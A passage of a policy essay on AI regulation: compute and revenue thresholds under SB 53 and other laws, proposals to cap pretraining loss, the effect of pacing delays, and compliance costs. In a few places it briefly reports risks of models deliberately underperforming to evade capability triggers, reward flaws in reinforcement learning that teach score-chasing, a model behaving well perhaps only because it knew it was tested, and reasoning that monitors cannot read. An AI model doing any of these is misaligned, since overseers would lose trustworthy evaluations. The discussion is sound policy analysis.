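A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. If Mythos or Fable qualifies, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. But most of the duties concern particular models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), whose analysis covers SB 53 as amended that September, the safety framework and the duty to publish a transparency report before release apply to a developer's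 frontier models. The bill encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other foundation models. Anthropic could therefore release a frontier-advancing model trained with under 10^26 operations without California requiring a report on it. The company publishes a system card for each major model anyway, so the immediate loss of information may be small.

The effect would be larger for a rival that had never trained a model above the threshold. SB 53 would impose none of these duties on that company, even if it earned billions of dollars a year and had a model that matched Opus 4.6.

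Two questions about how the definition applies remain unsettled, and the answers could put some of these models back above 10^26. The first is how to count compute across successive versions of a model. SB 53 counts the original training run and whatever the developer later does to "a preceding foundation model", so the total should accumulate if each version continues training the last. Anthropic's clarification about reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether its figures include the operations from earlier versions. The second is how to treat distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on Mythos's outputs. The definition doesn't mention distillation, so a lawyer could argue either that the larger model's compute counts or that the smaller model is a new one with its own total.

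The disclosure probably changes less in Europe. A model trained with considerably less than 10^26 operations can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

The disclosure also bears on an American dispute from the same week. On 30 November Sacks, who had by then left the administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his complaint that this was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, and a threshold near 10^27 would cover none of them. Sacks's concern about cost is stronger. At Heim and Koessler's price for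 a 10^26 run, a 10^25 run would have cost roughly $7 million in 2024, which many start-ups could afford.

### How efficiency loosens a fixed threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that such improvements make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is 10^26 ÷ g^t.

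The table compares the sixfold rate with two slower rates, chosen for illustration.

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 68 months |

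If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that used 10^26 operations can be trained with less compute than even the European threshold after 15 months. If it improves 1.5-fold a year, that takes more than five years. The threshold therefore remains a meaningful guide to capability longest when algorithms improve slowly, which is also when there is least for it to catch.

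The sixfold figure is uncertain because such estimates depend heavily on which models researchers compare. Some developers have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the comparison starts from one of their models, the next developer to match it will seem to have made a huge advance.

Cheaper computing, by contrast, brings more developers over the threshold. When SB 53 became law, the law firm Orrick warned of this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), noting that advances in computing and continued investment could take more models past 10^26 operations. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost about $34 million two years later. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at once, because ordinary companies can afford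 to cross it while some of the strongest models can be trained without reaching it.

A defender of thresholds can answer that the first company to reach a dangerous capability will usually use far more compute than those that follow. If so, the threshold will cover that company, and regulators will learn of the danger before others can match the model with less compute. Nesov's guesses give this some support. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods have since become three times as efficient, so a second Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26. But another year in which efficiency improved sixfold would reduce that to 1.7 × 10^25, so the early warning helps only if legislators act within that year.

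### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it before training begins, and that outsiders can verify it. They consider it better for this purpose than the other proposed metrics, but they don't treat it as a measure of danger. They think evaluations and risk assessments, rather than compute alone, should determine what safeguards a model needs.

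California's advisers reached a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. They recommend against defining a law's scope by training compute alone, because training methods keep changing and compute doesn't reflect how people use a model. They do accept compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", in a passage quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

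A filter of this kind should be set low, because if it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for a test, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may test the model at all. The EU AI Act comes close to this design, since companies can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 instead sets a high threshold and imposes its duties on developers who cross it without any closer examination. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore a weak argument for the way California uses compute.

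In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and extra computing when the model is used can all improve a model with little extra training compute. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained the small Llama on over four times as much text, so by the formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A threshold set between the two would still cover Falcon and miss the better model.

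Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, believes that legislators keep writing laws for AI technology that has changed by the time the laws apply. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the EU first planned to regulate particular uses of AI, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models became important. Developers then shifted towards letting models think for longer during use, which made thresholds on pretraining compute "onerous and confusing". Leicht adds that only a year later, it would have been hard to identify frontier models using the thresholds in SB 1047.

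The American laws avoid part of this problem because they count reinforcement learning. They are still vulnerable to the next change in method, and Kaplan's disclosure strongly supports Leicht's general point because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year. Leicht also doubts the main alternative, a capability trigger, because developers might train a model specifically for its tests or have the model underperform on purpose to escape regulation. Compute has an advantage here, since making a model act less capable doesn't reduce the number of operations the developer has already performed.

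Checking the count is harder than Heim and Koessler suggest in their defence, at least from outside the company. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure he considered a figure a quarter as large. California also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but Nesov puts Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of weeks and report totals that differ fourfold. An inspector with access to company records could resolve most of this uncertainty.

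### Revenue, spending and combined tests

SB 53 already combines compute with revenue. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue has to produce only a basic transparency report and incident reports.

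Adding a revenue threshold can only shorten the list of companies with full duties. Under SB 53, a developer must exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue threshold spares smaller companies these duties but does not bring in a strong model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below the threshold.

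Spending is closer than compute to what matters, and legislators have tried using it as a threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill covered developers that had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million on training frontier models in total. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. For models made by fine-tuning an existing one, it would have paired a separate compute threshold with a cost of $10 million. It would also have adjusted its dollar figures each year for inflation.

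Cost thresholds also loosen over time as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in mid-2024. If prices fell by 30% a year, it would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 two years later, and better algorithms would make each operation more productive. Adjusting the threshold for general inflation would loosen it further by raising the dollar figure.

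A different kind of developer test would cover any company whose total yearly spending on AI development passes a stated sum, and would apply the duties to its most capable models regardless of the compute used to train each one. Anthropic would then have to report on Opus 4.6 whether or not the model crossed 10^26. Regulators could avoid disputes about which training runs to add together, and a company could not escape the duties by dividing its work among several cheaper models. The law could also require that the company has trained a general-purpose model above a low threshold, such as 10^25, to exclude companies like a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection. This seems the best developer-based option for well-funded laboratories, but it would still miss a small team that built a strong model cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's.

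Only a test of the model itself can deal with a team that builds a highly capable model with relatively little compute. A law could set a low compute threshold, require a short capability test of every model above it, and apply the heavier duties only to models that the test finds highly capable. More developers would have to count operations and run tests, and the tests would have all the weaknesses of capability triggers. The EU's power to designate individual models is a less burdensome version of the same idea, but it relies on officials noticing which models to designate.

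California's legislators recognized that their definition might miss some dangerous models, and they included a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Ziosi noted in November, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), that which companies the rules should cover is still an open design choice.

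The reply holds up on the question of which companies the law burdens. A start-up that trains a modest model has no duties under SB 53, however fast AI progresses. Neither does one that fine-tunes a giant model built by another company, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A sceptic who worries about crushing small companies can rely on these limits. But the sceptic cannot rely on the law having no effect until dangerous capabilities appear, because large developers take on its duties by using enough compute, whatever their models can do.

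Even the protection for small companies may not last. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the Governor of California on 18 November, set out recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

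## Rules that adjust to a measured trend

"Follow the trend, not the launch" is sensible advice for a legislator reading the news, but a rule needs more detail. It has to name a measure, say who reads it and say what changes when the reading does. Legislators and AI companies have four main designs to choose from:

- **Scheduled review:** officials reconsider the law on fixed dates.
- **Power to update:** an agency can change the law's definitions without a new act of the legislature.
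- **Automatic adjustment:** a formula moves a threshold whenever a published index moves.
- **Growth limits:** developers may not exceed a set level of capability, or a set rate of improvement.

### Review dates and powers to update

SB 53 relies on scheduled review. By 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can change them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028, a year after the advice, and in the meantime better algorithms would allow even more capable models to stay below the threshold.

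The department's first report is due four weeks after Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below the law's threshold, so an obvious question for the report is whether the threshold should be lower. Anthropic itself has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

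The EU AI Act combines a slow review with a faster way to make updates. The European Commission must report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is roughly the time OpenAI took to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

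An agency can act sooner than a legislature, but a company that accepted a law because it applied only to the largest companies may find that officials have extended it. The Commission's power to do this is limited, since it can move the threshold and add indicators but can't create new duties. Neither law requires anyone to act on a measured trend, so officials could read the time-horizon data and leave the definitions unchanged.

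### Letting a formula move the threshold

A formula removes that discretion. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation. A law could likewise lower its compute threshold each year in line with a statistical agency's estimate of how much training efficiency had improved.

An error in the estimated rate of efficiency improvement compounds. If the agency estimated sixfold improvement a year and the actual improvement was threefold, the threshold would be twice as strict as intended after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. Efficiency estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

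A law could instead define the frontier by relative position, covering every model within, say, 10 points of the leader on a capability index. The threshold would then depend on whether unreleased models can count as the leader. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model, scored 179.4, and a model that Anthropic was using only internally in November scored 186.3. If only released models count, the threshold is 169.4, which narrowly covers Claude Fable 5 at 169.9. If internal models count, it rises to 176.3, which excludes Fable 5 and narrowly covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4.

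A relative definition also covers more companies each year when the leader stops improving, because slower companies catch up. This happens even though no model has become more dangerous. A sceptic who was told that a slowdown would lighten the regulatory burden could fairly object.

### Limits on growth

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

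Anthropic's unreleased models illustrate what such a limit could do. Their score on the company's index rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in three months. At 13.6 points a year, the trend Anthropic had fitted to its earlier frontier models, the gain would have been 3.4 points. If a government had capped growth at that rate, Anthropic would have had to wait until about May 2027 to reach its November score.

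This calculation assumes that all points on the index are equal steps. Lewis disputes this assumption, so a limit on the level of capability is easier to defend than a limit on its growth rate.

Demand for some way to slow AI development had been growing inside the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

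### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a measure for such limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

To measure loss, a developer takes text the model has not seen and records the probability p the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, the same as for a random choice between two equally likely tokens.

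Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass each one until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also called for limits that labs would pass only after showing adequate safeguards.

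The proposal resembles an if-then commitment, but the trigger is a general measure of ability instead of a specific danger such as help with weapons. Pachocki thinks this measure is informative because changes in loss have coincided with new abilities. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he associates GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 with the start of productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Loss is also practical to use because it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

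The links between loss and abilities are clear only in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reprints a remark by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to choose a limit that takes effect just before a dangerous ability appears. Pachocki named neither a limit nor a milestone, and Abu-Fadel notes that the proposal leaves open who would check compliance.

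### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first drawback is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's own losses to show this, together with scores on Anthropic's version of the index, which differ slightly from Epoch AI's public ones. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same figures:

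| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Anthropic's loss was measured on its own data, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures.

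Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. If that is right, a low loss would work better as a trigger for further tests than as a limit on its own, because a model with a higher loss may still be too capable to exempt.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training partly on a different objective. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as arguing that the developer would sacrifice almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company can lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about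 the one it has.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example of how a developer could get around such a limit. A very capable model could work without ever using the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. Ambiguous cases are harder, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at a time, because it may have good technical reasons to do so.

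The third drawback concerns safety, because developers can respond to a rule that limits only pretraining by starting from smaller models and applying much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards a model can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, where lower is better, fell as the underlying model got larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

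This evidence is thin because it comes from four models by one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the audit. By contrast, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the models doing the monitoring improve as well. The disagreement is over whether a stronger pretrained model or a weaker one under heavier reinforcement learning is harder to control, and neither company has published enough to settle it.

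Kaplan's first drawback shows that the proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other measurements", but it doesn't refute Pachocki, who had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. However, they consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would come too late to prevent the development it is most meant to slow.

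### A lull that ended quickly

Under a rule that tracked only OpenAI's loss figures, progress would have appeared to stall around the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, although the index and the time horizon were both rising. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

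In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI were largely based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the way to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that pretraining no longer mattered much.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, loss would have fallen from o3's 0.902 in April 2025 to 0.8 around the end of 2029. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732.

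The size of the acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's index scores did not accelerate as much, according to 机器之心, so a sevenfold change in loss probably did not mean a sevenfold change in progress.

Even so, the figures support the serious objection that a trend-following rule loosened during a lull may not tighten in time. Suppose officials had relaxed a loss-based rule in 2025 and needed six months to restore it. At the 2026 rate, loss would have fallen by 0.078 in those six months, slightly more than it fell over the previous three years.

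A fixed limit avoids this problem because it works even if nobody notices the acceleration. If developers had agreed in 2025 to stop at 0.8 until their monitoring improved, the limit would not have constrained them during the lull but would have started to in 2026. This is the strongest argument for conditional rules, although nobody in 2025 had much reason to pick 0.8.

### Who holds the measurements

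Officials can't calculate these losses themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own test data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The index comparison has a similar weakness because, as 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations, and had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

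Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies. The third party would have to keep the set secret, because a model trained on the answers would show a misleadingly low loss and look more capable than it is. A developer trying to escape a limit would instead need to raise its model's loss, and an outsider could detect this only by inspecting the training data and code.

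Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could do that work. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Access matters most for unreleased models. Anthropic's November model scored 6.9 points above its best public one, and an official who tracked only released models would have missed that gain.

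Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. If a developer worsened its loss while its index score kept rising, the mismatch would reveal the manipulation.

Anthropic had already begun to publish figures of the last kind. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes three measures that the company introduced in September 2026:

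- how much AI research and development AI carries out
- how well people oversee AI agents, which increasingly delegate work to other agents
- how the company divides its computing power between different uses

Anthropic chose the last measure partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most inputs to research. The other two depend more on judgement. For instance, a company has to decide whether an engineer who approves a model's plan is leading the research or merely signing it off. None of the three measures came with a level at which Anthropic would have to slow down.

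### How much time a delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The delay is useful evidence about what a growth limit could achieve, although the company chose it and no index-based rule required it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A likely reason is that Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and can apply what it learns when the large run starts. Larsen and colleagues call such a store of unused progress an overhang and expect a loss limit to create one too. If a company later abandoned the limit, or thieves stole its methods, capabilities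 could jump almost back to the original trend.

In models of AI progress, repeated delays slow development more than a single delay does. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where they delay superintelligence by 37 and 126 days respectively. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model, but it remains modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

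Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes six further generations of Claude and finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Six waits would delay progress by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. These results all come from models of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The mechanism behind them is plausible, though, and it suggests that a growth limit must cover research on better methods as well as large training runs to gain much time.

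### Tightening fast and loosening slowly

A rule can avoid overreacting to a brief lull by tightening faster than it loosens. It could tighten within a month of one measure passing its threshold and loosen only after a year of readings below the thresholds. A year is a reasonable minimum because even a large slowdown can take most of a year to detect.

Suppose a law tightens when any one of four measures crosses its threshold. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the law will tighten needlessly in about 19% of years. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the reading first would make this less frequent but delay tightening by a few weeks.

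Sceptics have a better complaint, which is that the law may fail to loosen when AI stalls. Suppose that AI has stalled and that each of four measures independently has an 80% chance of staying quiet for the year. If the law loosens only when all four are quiet, it will do so in just 41% of such years. Its advocates told legislators to follow the trend, but the rule would do so reliably only when AI is advancing.

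Requiring three of the four measures to be flat raises the chance of relief in a real stall to 82%, and a fair version would make the relief automatic so that an agency couldn't withhold it. The rule still would not have granted relief in August 2025. Loss was flat, but the capability index and the time horizon were both rising, so at most two of the four measures were flat.

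## What transparency laws require and what they cost

Transparency rules apply to covered developers as soon as they take effect, whether AI is advancing quickly or not at all, so a sceptic will mainly want to know how burdensome the rules are.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, the companies above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Such a company must:

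- publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons
- publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outsiders played in them
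- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, but only from large developers.

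The law sets no safety standard. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that a company chooses its own methods and must then follow them. This rewards vague drafting, because vague commitments are harder to break. A company could also see a model's test results, raise one of its own thresholds so that the model no longer crosses it, and wait up to a month to explain the change.

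The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, including one that removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger has to rely on older state law, which protects employees who report legal violations. The protection covers more models than the rest of SB 53 does, because it applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. A safety employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk from a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even though the company does not have to publish a report on it.

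### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and duties. The main differences are in deadlines, checks and fees.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
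| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who pays the state's costs | Taxpayers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. That office may consider additional reporting requirements, so the burden in New York can grow without a new law.

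The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. It requires a large developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the auditor verifies only compliance with the law's transparency duties, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

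The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to more than the American laws require. They send regulators a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

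### Estimates and who made them

The official cost estimates for SB 53 cover state spending but not companies' spending. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a July 2025 version that gave most of the work to the Department of Justice, which expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. Legislators later moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the September version, estimated that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year and said the yearly review of definitions might cost hundreds of thousands.

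Anthropic, which expected the law to cover it, wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This suggests that the extra cost to those companies would be small. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, since the bill would require competitors to do work that Anthropic was already paying for. It warned that without a law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If so, the law also burdens companies by limiting their freedom to make those cuts.

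The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which lobby for business and technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In their joint letter, as printed in the Legislature's analysis, they complained of "significant costs" but gave no figure. They specifically objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error", a 15-day deadline that might expire before the facts were known, and the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes.

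The first two objections are weaker than they sound. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. The request for time to correct mistakes is more reasonable, at least for missing or incomplete documents.

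The same groups also complained that SB 53 covered too few companies. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Large technology companies would gain if the rules also bound their smaller rivals, but the groups' argument about risk is sound.

### Fixed, per-release and per-event costs

Neither the official analyses nor the letters provide a sound estimate of what a developer spends, so the calculation below uses invented staff numbers. It assumes that each employee costs $500,000 a year, twice what the Department of Justice's estimate implies for each of its positions. It also assumes that New York and Illinois each spend $2 million a year on administration and that five companies split each state's cost equally.

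| Cost | Assumption | Amount | If AI progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the framework | Half a person-year | $250,000 a year | Unchanged |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | A quarter of a person-year | $125,000 a year | Mostly unchanged |
| Whistleblower channel and legal checks | Half a person-year | $250,000 a year | Unchanged |
| New York and Illinois fees | Two shares of $400,000 | $800,000 a year | Unchanged, or higher |
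| Illinois audit | $1 million fee and one person-year | $1.5 million a year | Mostly unchanged |
| Writing a release report | Three people for a month | $125,000 per release | Falls if there are fewer releases |
| Tests behind the report | Nine people for two months | $750,000 per release | Falls if there are fewer releases |
| Investigating and reporting an incident | Six people for a month | $250,000 per incident | Uncertain |

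Writing a framework from scratch might take another two person-years, or $1 million, but only once.

Suppose a developer releases six frontier models and has one reportable incident in a year of fast progress, but releases two models and has no incidents in a slow year. Under California's law alone, its compliance costs fall from about $6.1 million in the fast year to $2.4 million in the slow one, a drop of 61%. Under all three state laws, they fall from $8.4 million to $4.7 million. That drop is only 45% because the costs of the Illinois audit and the state fees don't depend on the number of releases.

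Most of the savings come from testing, which the leading developers were already doing before any law required them to report on it. Without the tests, the cost under all three laws falls by only 19%, from $3.9 million to $3.2 million. Different salaries would change the totals much more than the percentages. Even the highest total, $8.4 million, is less than 2% of revenue for the smallest company with full duties.

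The number of releases may not fall when progress slows. A company whose models are improving slowly could release small upgrades more often to keep customers interested, and each substantially modified version needs a report. Each report would probably take less work, though, because little would have changed since the last one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 version of the bill that expressly let developers reuse an earlier answer if their reasoning was the same. The final law has no such clause, but it requires only summaries and doesn't forbid repetition.

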